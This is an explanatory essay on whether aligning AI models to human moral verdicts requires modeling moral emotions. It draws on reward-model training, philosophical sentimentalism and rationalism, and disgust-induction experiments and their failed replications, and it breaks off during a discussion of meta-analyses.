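# Whether aligning AI models to human moral judgments requires modeling moral emotions

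## What the question asks: moral emotions, moral judgments and reward models

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in ways people can morally accept. Developers do much of this work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by asking people to judge the models' answers and then training the models to produce answers that people judge well. These judgments record what people concluded but not what they felt while judging. Moral judgment often comes with disgust, guilt or indignation, and philosophers and psychologists dispute how far those feelings produce it. The question is whether a system can match human moral judgments without modeling these emotions.

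A car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family has heard that dog meat tastes good, so they cook the body and eat it for dinner. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) wrote this story for *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* to trigger disgust without a victim. Of the 180 adults they interviewed in Brazil and the United States, 72% said it would bother them to witness the act. About a third saw some possible harm in it: 23% thought the family might harm itself, mostly through illness, and 10% named another possible victim. The researchers did not ask about burying the dog in the garden, but few people would object to that, although the outcome for the dog is the same.

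Suppose most people call the meal wrong and the burial fine, and a system learns from those two verdicts alone. Several rules fit both verdicts. It could be wrong to eat dogs, to eat an animal one has kept as a companion, or to do something that disgusts most onlookers. In a town where dog meat is ordinary food and disgusts nobody, the meal would still be wrong under the first rule but not under the third. More verdicts would narrow the choice, but it is less clear that they would narrow it to the right rule if the system could not tell what disgusts people.

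Haidt and his co-authors asked people six questions after each story, including whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the respondent, and whether somebody should stop or punish the actor. A dataset of verdicts includes only the answer about wrongness.

### Moral judgments

A moral judgment, or verdict, is a person's or a model's assessment that an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Psychologists have measured it in many ways, which *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) sorts into four classes. Evaluations rate something as good or bad and apply to almost anything, including accidents and jokes. Norm judgments state what is permissible, forbidden or required. Wrongness judgments mark an intentional act as a violation of a moral norm, and blame judgments concern how much reproach a person deserves.

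People's moral judgments can depend on how the question is worded. Malle describes an experiment in which people judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected their ratings of how bad the theft was, but not their ratings of how morally wrong it was. A model might therefore match people on one kind of judgment but not another, so anyone claiming that a model "agrees with human moral judgment" needs to specify what the people were asked.

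### Moral emotions

A moral emotion is one that right or wrong conduct typically arouses, such as guilt, indignation, contempt, compassion or moral disgust. In *The Moral Emotions*, Haidt (2003) identifies these emotions by two features. People can feel them readily when they have no personal stake in the event, and the emotions incline people to act in ways that benefit others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between moral emotions and other emotions. As a rougher test, Haidt suggests imagining a perfectly selfish creature and asking which human emotions it would lack. It might dislike losing its property, but it would feel nothing on reading about an injustice to a stranger.

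In Haidt's account, *disgust* started as a guard on what people put in their mouths and then spread to the body more widely, so that people feel it toward those who break local rules about sex, eating or drugs. In many languages, people also use the word for disgust to describe cruelty, hypocrisy and betrayal. In all these cases, disgust moves people to avoid the object, expel it or wash off its traces. People refuse to wear a sweater that once belonged to someone they regard as evil, even after it has been laundered.

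Researchers disagree about whether disgust belongs on the list. Russell (2025), in *Moral Emotions*, reviews several positions. One is that bad character of any kind can arouse disgust. Another is that only breaches of norms about the body can. A third is that people who call a swindle "disgusting" are angry and are using the word as a metaphor. If the third position is right, the word "disgusting" in a text can be evidence of anger, which matters for any attempt to infer emotions from language.

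People feel *guilt* when they believe they have caused harm, loss or distress, and most strongly when the victim is someone close to them. A guilty person thinks "I did a bad thing", whereas an ashamed person thinks "I am bad". Guilt moves people to confess, apologize and make amends. Because it concerns one's own conduct, it plays little direct part in judging a stranger's act, though someone judging the act may imagine how guilty they would feel in the stranger's place.

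*Indignation* is anger at a wrong, including a wrong done to someone else. Haidt places it in the anger family, whose typical causes are unfairness, betrayal and unjustified insult. According to Russell's review, harm arouses more anger when it looks intentional. Indignation moves people to punish. In a study Haidt reports, viewers of film scenes about injustice rated alternative endings. They were most satisfied when they saw the wrongdoer suffer in a way that fitted the offence and know why. Anger can also lead people to talk things over with the offender, particularly in the longer run.

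The scheme of avoiding, repairing and punishing is a simplification. A single act can arouse several emotions at once. According to *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, watching someone break a moral norm at another person's expense can provoke indignation, contempt and disgust together. Emotions and responses also don't match one to one. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) had 257 Dutch adults report the violations they encountered over two weeks. Anger was associated with harsher punishment of every kind, while disgust was associated with indirect punishment, such as gossip.

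Even so, moral emotions carry information that a judgment of right or wrong lacks. Two people may both call an act wrong, but one may want the offender punished while the other wants never to see him again.

### How developers train a reward model

A reward model is a model, trained on human preferences, that gives each response a single score, which developers then use to train another model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure:

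1. Developers write guidelines about the qualities they want, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.
2. Annotators, often paid crowdworkers, read a prompt with two responses and mark the response they prefer.
3. The developers train a neural network on these comparisons. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers.

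Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the same preferences shape the result.

Suppose the prompt tells the story of the dog and asks whether the family did wrong. Response A says that they did, because the dog was a companion and deserved respect, while Response B says that they did not, because nobody suffered. The annotator picks one. Strictly, this is a preference between two pieces of text, which falls into none of Malle's four classes. The verdict on the family therefore enters the data only indirectly, through the answer the annotator likes better.

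To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. The model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where P is a probability and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 1/2, a coin flip. If A scores 1 point more than B, it gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A lead of 2 points gives about 88%, and a deficit of 1 point about 27%. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score has no meaning in isolation.

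Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices that annotators made. Each comparison pulls on the scores with a strength proportional to the probability that the model had given to the rejected response. The pull therefore weakens as the model becomes confident of the annotator's choice, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens to concentrating on the hard examples. Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B. An annotator who chooses A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and one who chooses B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If 73 annotators in 100 choose A, the pulls balance and the gap stays at about 1.

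The gap thus reflects how often people choose A over B. It would be the same whether the seventy-three people who chose A recoiled from the meal or merely found A more polite. Annotators may also have reasons unrelated to the family. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a labeler who prefers the longer response because it looks more helpful and one who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. It adds that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

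A reward model can still respond to emotional cues, because it computes its score from the text and can use any feature that helps predict the choices, including signs that a story will disgust people. Experiments are needed to measure how much information about emotion it loses in practice.

### Three meanings of "modeling moral emotions"

People who ask whether an AI system needs to model moral emotions can have quite different things in mind.

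The most straightforward way to model moral emotions is with an *explicit emotion variable*, an emotion rating or term that designers put into a model or its training signal. Annotators could rate their disgust from 1 to 7 each time they state a preference, and the reward model could learn to predict both the rating and the preference. Designers could also subtract points from an agent's reward whenever it harms someone and call the penalty guilt, though the name wouldn't show whether the penalty works like guilt in a person.

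A *learned emotion representation* is an internal pattern that represents an emotion concept and that a model forms without being trained specifically to do so. Language models learn by predicting text. People who write about eating a pet often mention revulsion, so a pattern that tracks what people find revolting would help a model predict such text. Researchers can look for this pattern in the model's internal activity, but finding it would not show that the model uses it in moral judgments. A model might use a pattern for disgust when writing fiction but not when judging whether an act is wrong.

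The most demanding meaning is an *emotional state in the model itself*. The model would have to be disgusted or guilty in some sense, not just represent the disgust or guilt of others. At a minimum, its appraisal of some conduct would have to cause a change in the model that then pushed it toward avoiding, repairing or punishing. Some philosophers would also require that the state feel like something to the model. A psychologist who has studied many respondents can predict which stories will disgust the next one without feeling disgust at the time, and a model could in principle do the same. Evidence that a model represents an emotion is therefore not by itself evidence that it has one.

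### Two aims of alignment

"Matching human moral judgments" is also ambiguous. It can mean *predicting human verdicts*, which researchers can test directly by holding back some of the cases that people have judged and counting how often the model's predictions match the verdicts. If people condemn the family that ate its dog, a successful model predicts the condemnation, whatever caused it and whether or not it was justified.

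The other aim is for the system to *act well in new situations*, including ones nobody has judged yet. Predicting moral judgments accurately does not guarantee this, even in people. Malle notes that people show different patterns of answers when asked what they would do in a dilemma than when asked what is permissible, so he distinguishes moral decisions from moral judgments. Whether a system acts well also depends on what "well" means. Haidt observes that disgust has been a major factor in the condemnation of homosexuals. Many people would deny that a model was acting well if it reproduced every verdict of that kind, even though its predictions would be accurate.

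The answer may differ across combinations of meaning and aim. An explicit disgust rating might not help predict verdicts if a language model can already predict from a story how people will react to it. The rating might still be useful for acting well, because it would let designers see which verdicts rest on disgust and decide how much weight to give them. An emotional state in the model might be irrelevant to prediction. Whether it matters for acting well depends partly on an old philosophical dispute between sentimentalists, who hold that emotions are essential to moral judgment, moral knowledge or moral facts, and rationalists, who hold that moral judgment rests essentially on reasoning or other non-emotional thought.

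How useful guilt is to a model depends on the model's task. A model that only has to predict what people will say about strangers' acts may have little use for it. But an AI agent that has deleted a user's files by mistake should notice the harm, admit to it and try to restore the files, which is roughly what guilt moves people to do. A plain rule to report and repair damage might be enough for the accidents its designers foresaw. For other accidents, the agent would need a more general way of recognizing that it has wronged someone, and whether that requires anything like guilt is an open question.

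## The philosophical arguments, and whether verdicts can be predicted without emotions

Sentimentalists agree that emotions are essential to morality but disagree about the role they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) illustrates the options with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman spends a whole day installing a skylight for a neighbor he barely knows, work that would normally cost more than 600 euros. He asks for nothing, and the neighbor and his wife eat lunch in front of him without offering him any. A few days later the neighbor suggests that they take a diving course together. The handyman sees a chance for the neighbor to return the favor and says he would love to come but can't afford the 150 euros, and the neighbor goes alone.

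Most readers will feel some anger or dislike toward the neighbor, and most will judge that he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists make four different claims about how the feeling relates to the verdict:

- *Explanatory*: readers reach the verdict because of the feeling.
- *Judgment*: the verdict consists at least partly in the feeling, or is a belief about feelings.
- *Epistemic*: the feeling justifies the verdict, or is how readers know that the neighbor did wrong.
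- *Metaphysical*: what makes the act wrong is how people feel about it, or would feel under suitable conditions.

These claims are logically independent. A philosopher can hold that acts are right or wrong whatever anyone feels, but that we learn which are which through our emotions, much as we can detect a gas leak by its smell. Another can hold that anger causes our verdicts but gives us no good reason for them. Experiments on people who judge while disgusted or angry are mainly relevant to the explanatory claim, because only that claim is directly about causes.

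### Sentimentalism from Hume to Nichols

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that reasoning could inform a moral judgment but not produce one. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, illustrates this with the example of an action that will kill many innocent people. We can predict the deaths by reasoning, but reasoning alone cannot lead us to reject the action unless we care about the people.

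In Hume's account, we approve or disapprove of a person's character when we consider it apart from our own interests. Through sympathy, we then feel the pleasures and pains that this character brings to others. This raises a problem, since we sympathize more with friends than with strangers but don't think a stranger's honesty is worth less. Hume answered that people correct their first reactions. They would constantly contradict one another if everyone judged from their own position, so they learn to take up a common point of view and consider how a person's character affects the people around them.

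His friend Adam Smith relied on imagination instead. In Smith's account, we put ourselves in the place of the people involved and compare what we would feel with what they seem to feel. An act deserves blame if an impartial spectator would share the victim's resentment. Smith also thought that most everyday verdicts apply general rules, which people built up from their emotional reactions to earlier cases. Someone can therefore condemn a theft without feeling anything at that moment.

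For both philosophers, the emotions that matter are those that have been corrected in some way. A record of how disgusted or angry each annotator felt would not include this correction.

Hume's other main argument concerns motivation, and philosophers now usually put it in three steps. First, someone who judges that she ought to stop downloading pirated films has at least some motivation to stop. Second, beliefs about facts do not motivate anyone by themselves. A moral judgment must therefore be, at least in part, something other than a belief about facts, such as an emotion or a desire. Some critics reject the first premise because they think a person could sincerely believe an act wrong and not care. The philosopher John McDowell rejects the second, arguing that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can move her to act without any separate desire. If the argument is sound, a program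 that labels acts "wrong" but has no tendency to avoid them is not making moral judgments, however well it predicts the ones people make.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that a moral judgment is an emotion. He thinks emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, and that their function is to detect things that matter to us. He defines a moral sentiment as a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions about a kind of act, such as anger when others steal and guilt when we steal. When a particular theft triggers the disposition, the resulting anger is the judgment that the theft was wrong. But people seem able to judge a theft wrong while feeling nothing, and to feel guilty without judging that they did wrong. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgment.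 He adds that even if they were both, it would not follow that judgments consist of emotions, since two things can always occur together without one being made of the other.

Shaun Nichols gives emotions a less direct role. He suggests that people treat a rule as moral when it forbids something that upsets them anyway. The emotional dispositions involved, such as distress at the suffering of others, are not in themselves moral. This would explain why people think the rule against hitting a colleague would hold even if the boss abolished it, but that the rule against wearing pajamas to the office depends on the boss. Once people have a rule, they can apply it without feeling anything. In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols argues that emotions and internally represented rules contribute independently to moral judgment, and that the two fit together so well partly because of cultural evolution,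 in which rules that match people's emotions are more likely to survive.

### Rationalist replies

Immanuel Kant saw emotions as distortions of moral thought or, at best, as consequences of it (Kauppinen, 2022, *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*). He proposed a test that any rational agent could apply: act only on a principle that you could also will to be a universal law. Suppose someone wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the plan would no longer work. A person can follow this argument without feeling anything about the lender.

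Jeanette Kennett defended a Kantian view with evidence about autistic people in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She argued that some autistic people have trouble sensing what others feel but care deeply about doing right, and work out explicit rules for it. She concluded that moral agency requires a concern to act for good reasons but does not require empathy. Her argument counts against sentimentalists who base morality on empathy. It is weaker against other sentimentalists, who can reply that caring deeply about doing right is itself an emotional attitude.

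Joshua May's rationalism draws more on psychology. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) argues that moral judgment rests on inference, much of it fast and unconscious. He compares it to watching the opening of a film. Viewers who see two sad, tired people in separate rooms of the same home infer that a couple has just had a fight, without consciously going through the steps. In the same way, people base their moral verdicts on quick inferences about how much harm an act caused, whether the agent intended it, and whether he acted or merely let something happen.

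According to May, emotions often result from moral judgments. People feel sorry for a student who missed classes because of a car accident, but not for one who left town with friends, because they have already judged the two absences differently. May accepts that emotions can also influence verdicts, but only in ways that also occur outside morality. A video of Syrian refugees may arouse compassion, which draws the viewer's attention to suffering she had overlooked, and she then concludes that her country should take them in. Surprise at a mathematical claim can redirect attention in the same way, even though mathematical judgments aren't based on emotion. May also argues that incidental emotions barely change verdicts and that faulty reasoning can explain the moral failings of psychopaths.

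Kauppinen replies in *What Is Sentimentalism?* that much of this does not refute sentimentalism. Hume had already accepted that a great deal of reasoning about the facts comes before a moral sentiment, but he denied that such reasoning could produce a verdict on its own. In Kauppinen's example, we conclude that Clinton did something wrong because he lied and lying is wrong. The inference is sound if both premises are true, but it doesn't explain where the premise that lying is wrong comes from. Some rationalists call that premise self-evident, while many sentimentalists say that people generalize from the resentment they feel at particular lies. Kauppinen objects that May shows we reason from moral principles, but not how we arrive at those principles by reasoning.

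Kauppinen also points to a parallel between emotions and moral principles. Natural selection plausibly gave social animals a tendency to react badly to cheating, insults and greedy sharing, and other primates react similarly. People's moral principles condemn much the same conduct. Kauppinen thinks sentimentalists can explain this match while rationalists have to call it a coincidence. But rationalists can explain it too. Cheating damages cooperation, which could be why natural selection made animals angry at it and also why people who think about how to live together condemn it. The match would then have a common cause, and neither the emotion nor the reasoning would have to produce the other.

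### Two causal theories: Haidt and Greene

Haidt's social intuitionist model is a theory of how people actually reach verdicts, not of how they should. It has four main links:

1. Someone hears about an act, and a sense that it is good or bad appears in her mind at once. She is not aware of any steps that led to it. This intuition causes her verdict.
2. If she needs to justify the verdict, she looks for arguments that support it.
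3. She gives these arguments to other people. When they persuade anyone, they usually do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener.
4. The mere fact that she has reached a verdict influences her friends, even if she gives no arguments.

Haidt adds two rarer links to his model. People sometimes reason their way to a verdict that goes against a weak intuition, and sometimes form a competing intuition by imagining themselves in another person's place. He presents the model as a plausible alternative to rationalism, not as an established fact.

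An intuition in Haidt's sense need not be a full-blown emotion. He insists that intuition is a kind of cognition, and his definition requires only that it include a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike. This makes his model easier to defend but less specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we do not consider everything we dislike morally wrong, so a theory of moral judgment has to explain what makes some dislikes moral.

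The psychologist Joshua Greene gives emotion a narrower role. His dual-process theory concerns two well-known dilemmas in which one death would save five people. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove.

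Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, attributes the difference to two conflicting processes. Something about pushing the man sets off an automatic negative emotional response, while a slower, more controlled process weighs one death against five and favors the push. The emotional response usually determines the verdict. The switch sets off a weaker response or none, so the weighing of lives determines the verdict instead. Greene therefore claims that automatic emotion drives disapproval of acts like the push, and that controlled thought drives approval of harm that saves more lives. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), Greene compares the brain to a camera with efficient but inflexible automatic settings and a flexible but inefficient manual mode.

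Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, objects that Greene misreads the evidence when he ties each process to one kind of verdict. He argues that slow thought goes with counterintuitive verdicts, whichever moral theory they fit. For example, a strict rule against lying forbids even a white lie that spares a friend's feelings. Many people would have to override their first reaction to obey that rule, even though it isn't utilitarian.

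### Why a cause of verdicts may be missing from a model of them

Even if Haidt or Greene is right that emotions cause many human verdicts, a model may not need to represent emotions to reproduce those verdicts.

Let s be a situation and a the person judging it. The judge feels an emotion E, which depends on both:

E = e(s, a)

The verdict J depends on the situation and the emotion:

J = j(s, E)

Suppose that everyone feels the same about a given situation. Then a drops out, E is just e(s), and

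J = j(s, e(s)) = g(s)

The function g maps situations directly to verdicts. The emotion is still a cause of the verdict, but a learner who sees enough situations with their verdicts can approximate g without a variable for it. Similarly, someone can learn which switch turns on which lamp without knowing about electric current.

Greene also concedes that a single system could in principle produce the judgments he attributes to two processes. It would weigh a few features of the situation: whether an act causes serious bodily harm, whether it harms a particular person or group, and whether it does something other than redirect an existing threat. With invented weights, these features might count 1, 1 and 3 points against an act, and each net life saved might count 1 point in its favor. Flipping the switch then gets 2 points against and 4 in favor, so it is acceptable, while the push gets 5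 against and 4 in favor, so it is not. The calculation reproduces the common verdict in both cases without modeling emotion.

The features that trigger the emotion are hard to identify. Greene called his three features a guess and expected other researchers to revise or replace them. Features proposed since then include intention, physical contact and direct force. A model trained on verdicts would have to learn whatever features trigger the emotion, even if it never represented the emotion itself.

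In a table comparing intuition with reasoning, Haidt's paper calls intuition "platform dependent", meaning that it depends on the brain and body that house it, whereas reasoning can move to any machine that follows rules. If he is right, a machine without a body might not be able to have human intuitions, but that would not stop it from predicting the judgments they produce.

### Three places where the argument weakens

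The argument depends on the assumptions that judges feel alike, that new cases resemble the old ones, and that there are enough verdicts to learn from. To illustrate what happens when these assumptions fail, imaginary judges Ines and Tom read three stories, each with a score for harm and a score for how disgusting it is. Ines is easily disgusted, so she multiplies the disgust score by 1.5, while Tom multiplies it by 0.5. Each then adds the harm score and calls the act wrong if the total is at least 5.

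| Story | Harm | Disgust | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a neighbor's bicycle | 7 | 0 | 7, wrong | 7, wrong |
| Burying the family dog | 1 | 0 | 1, fine | 1, fine |
| Eating the family dog | 1 | 4 | 1 + 6 = 7, wrong | 1 + 2 = 3, fine |

A model that sees only the stories can learn the verdicts on the theft and the burial perfectly. The two judges disagree about the meal, so the best the model can do there is predict "wrong" half the time, which is correct for the two judges together but no better than a coin flip for either of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for information that affects annotators' choices but is not given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context, and so is a passing mood.

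Telling the model who is judging would solve the problem for Ines and Tom without mentioning emotion. After seeing Ines condemn several disgusting but harmless acts, the model could predict that she would condemn the next one. To do this, it would have to estimate something about her that works like disgust sensitivity. Her verdicts alone would not show whether the cause was disgust or, say, a firm belief that some things deserve respect even when nobody gets hurt.

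When annotators only choose between responses, the strength of their feelings is also lost. Suppose that 60% of annotators are like Tom and 40% are like Ines, and they compare a joking response about the meal with a plain one. Those like Tom find the joke slightly better, by 1 point on some scale of value. Those like Ines find it revolting, and 10 points worse. On average the joke is worse by 3.4 points, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. But it wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them scores it about 0.4 higher than the plain response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives on average (a voting rule known as the *Borda count*), not by their average value. If the annotators had rated each response on a common scale,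 a model fitted to the ratings would have scored the plain one higher. Annotators could therefore supply the missing information, how strongly they react, without naming an emotion.

*The situations or the culture change.* Suppose developers use the model in a town where dog meat is ordinary food. The disgust number for the meal falls from 4 to 0, and people like Ines and Tom both call it fine. The model still predicts that half of them will condemn it, because the words of the story are the same. Developers could collect new verdicts in the town and retrain it. If they had built the model in two parts, one for what people feel and one for how feelings affect verdicts, they would need to update only the first, which they could do from menus and recipes without asking anyone a moral question. But the benefit depends on the second part staying the same, and people in the town might also differ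 in how much they let disgust affect their verdicts.

New kinds of conduct raise the same difficulty. For instance, a dataset may contain no verdicts about eating meat grown from a consenting person's cells. Someone who knows what disgusts people can make a reasonable guess about how they would judge it, but a model that has learned only which words tend to appear with condemnation might guess wrong.

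*Labeled cases are few.* If a developer has Ines's disgust ratings and the harm numbers, and knows that she adds them up, only her threshold is unknown, and a few well-chosen verdicts would locate it roughly. Without the ratings, a model has to learn which of the many details in each story disgust her. That may take thousands of verdicts, or the model may rely on a detail that only happens to fit. Large language models have less of this problem because their training text already includes a great deal about what people find disgusting.

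On that reading, a model is also likely to learn a representation of emotion, which would help it predict verdicts as well as text. So the argument against designing an emotion variable into a model doesn't apply to a learned one. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding emotion to a prompt shifted models' moral ratings. An internal representation of emotion could explain this shift, but so could simpler associations between words and verdicts.

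### What each view implies for AI models

The philosophical views differ most on whether a model needs emotional states of its own. The table shows what each view implies for the three meanings of "modeling moral emotions".

| View | Explicit emotion variable | Learned emotion representation | Emotional state in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory sentimentalism | Useful when judges or cultures differ, or verdicts are few | Likely to help prediction | Not needed to predict verdicts |
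| Judgment sentimentalism, in Prinz's form | Can help predict judgments | Can help predict judgments | Needed for the model to make moral judgments itself |
| Epistemic sentimentalism | Records part of people's evidence for their verdicts | Gives the model that evidence secondhand | Needed for firsthand moral knowledge |
| Metaphysical sentimentalism | Evidence of what is wrong, if the emotions are of the right kind | Useful if it tracks emotions of the right kind | Not needed, if human emotions settle what is wrong |
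| Rationalism, in May's form | Useful for seeing what drew people's attention | Helps predict what people notice and infer | Not needed |

Even a committed sentimentalist, then, can accept that a model doesn't need to feel anything to predict moral verdicts. This is especially clear on Nichols's and Smith's views, which allow people to apply a rule long after the feelings behind it have gone. Kauppinen goes further, suggesting that if people pick up their moral habits from others, emotions may indirectly explain the verdicts of someone who never responds emotionally. A language model could be in a similar position, since it learns from verdicts that human emotions helped to shape and can repeat them whether or not it feels anything.

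If Prinz is right, a model without emotions that outputs "the family did wrong" is reporting or imitating a moral judgment rather than making one. This affects what we should call the output, but the output could still match what people say in every case.

Epistemic sentimentalists can compare a model that relies on people's emotional reactions to a color-blind person who knows that a tomato is red because others told her. She can be right about many tomatoes, but she depends on what other people see. The model would likewise inherit people's mistakes unless it had some other way to check.

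Metaphysical sentimentalists face the hard question of whose emotions count. If an act were wrong simply because people disapproved of it, slavery would become right as soon as people approved of it. Most defenders of the view therefore appeal to how people would react under better conditions, for example if they were impartial and well informed, like Smith's spectator. On this view, a model trained to predict what its annotators feel today could predict those feelings perfectly and still be wrong about what is right.

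## Experiments that change people's emotions before they judge

If emotions cause moral judgments, then changing what people feel should change how they judge. Psychologists have tested this by making people disgusted, angry or amused and then asking them about conduct that had nothing to do with the feeling. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, distinguish three claims about what emotions do, each stronger than the last. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, give them names:

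- *Elicitation*: emotions follow from moral judgments. Someone who sees a mugging judges it wrong and gets angry as a result.
- *Amplification*: emotions make existing judgments harsher. An angry person condemns a tax cheat more severely than usual, but doesn't start to think that bad dancing is immoral.
- *Moralization*: emotions turn a non-moral matter into a moral one. A flash of disgust makes the difference between disliking smoking and thinking it wrong.

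Rationalists can accept elicitation, in which emotions follow from the verdict. If that were emotion's only role, a model that predicts verdicts could ignore emotions. Amplification would make emotion one of several influences on the verdict. Moralization would support sentimentalists most, because a feeling could then produce a verdict even when nothing in the case itself warranted one.

### Whether wrongdoing arouses disgust

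The claim that moral violations elicit emotions has the most support. In one experiment that Avramova and Inbar describe, people drank unpleasant liquids, looked at pictures of contaminants, or received unfair offers in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. All three experiences activated the facial muscle that raises the upper lip in disgust. Players whose muscle responded more strongly to an unfair offer were more likely to refuse it.

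*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) combined 78 studies with 10,617 participants and found that moral violations increased disgust by g = 0.55. The statistic g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The result was similar whether researchers asked people how they felt, took bodily measurements or observed behavior such as washing. In samples from Asian countries, however, the effect was only 0.19, which could have been due to chance.

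Some researchers doubt that these reactions are really disgust. Landy and Goodwin note that people may make a disgusted face on purpose to signal disapproval. *Is Moral Disgust Socially Learned?* (2023) examined conversations between mothers and children and found that even eight-year-olds understood disgust at moral wrongs only as a metaphor, if at all. If adults also mean disgust metaphorically, that would explain what they say about their feelings better than it explains their bodily reactions.

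### Hypnosis, foul smells and bitter drinks

Disgust is useful for testing the two stronger claims because people can feel it, for example from a bad smell, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Anger usually involves a belief that someone has behaved badly, so an experimenter who makes people angry may also change their moral beliefs.

In the earliest published experiments of this kind, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read stories about offenses such as shoplifting and bribery, and condemned the offenses more severely when the story contained their word. They also read a story with no offense, in which a student-council representative chose discussion topics that would interest people, and again judged him more harshly when the story contained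 their word. Avramova and Inbar call this result arguably the strongest experimental evidence for moralization.

Simone Schnall and her colleagues induced disgust in four ways. They sprayed "fart spray" near some participants, seated others at a filthy desk, showed a third group a film scene in which a drug addict searches a disgusting toilet, and asked a fourth to write about something revolting they had encountered. The smell made people's moral judgments harsher overall, while the desk, the film and the writing task did so only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. Kendall Eskine and his colleagues gave people a bitter or a sweet drink. Those who drank the bitter one judged wrongdoing more severely, though this effect appeared among political conservatives and not among liberals.

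Later experiments often failed to reproduce these results. The table pairs some early findings with later tests of similar methods, using effect sizes from Landy and Goodwin. The statistic d is calculated much like g, and a positive number means that disgust went with harsher judgment.

| Method | Early experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust linked to a word | 45 people, d = 0.53 | 61 people, d = 0.11 |
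| Foul smell | 120 people, d = 0.75 | 58 people, d = 0.10 |
| Disgusting film, after which half the group washed their hands | 43 people, d = 0.85 | 126 people, d = −0.02 |
| Unpleasant taste (or smell, in some later work) | 54 people, d = 1.16 | 323 people, d = −0.18 |

The two hand-washing experiments are the most closely matched pair. In the original, people who washed their hands after the film judged more leniently, supposedly because washing removed the disgust. The replication used the same procedure with almost three times as many people. It had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but found no effect. The other pairs differ in procedure. For example, the later word experiment used conditioning instead of hypnosis.

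The failures don't seem to be due to weak methods, since researchers in nearly all of them checked that participants had become disgusted. In one failed experiment by Schnall and her colleagues, people put their arms into a gooey substance. The researchers suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted the feeling when they judged. Landy and Goodwin object that this explanation could be used to dismiss any negative result unless someone specifies in advance how much disgust is too much. The bitter drink was also an obvious source of disgust, yet it produced one of the largest effects on record.

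### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis combined the results of 50 experiments, including 19 unpublished ones, and gave more weight to the more precise results. In these experiments, people became disgusted for reasons unrelated to the conduct they judged. The average effect was small (d = 0.11). If wrongness ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, disgust would raise the average rating by 0.22 points. A randomly chosen disgusted participant would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

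Even this figure may be too high. Published experiments averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03, which is what we would expect if researchers and journals favored positive results. Landy and Goodwin estimated the effect of such publication bias with a method called *trim-and-fill*:

1. Plot each published study's effect against its precision. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely, but evenly, on both sides of the average.
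2. Look for a gap. Among the small studies here, there were too many large positive effects and too few negative ones.
3. Add imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical, and recalculate the average.

Trim-and-fill added ten studies, and the average fell to −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. This correction is valid only if missing studies caused the gap. If small experiments used stronger methods, trim-and-fill would correct too much. This is a real possibility because effects differed by method. Tastes and smells had an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.15 for images and films and 0.08 for imagined or remembered events. But few studies used tastes or smells, so the 0.50 is uncertain.

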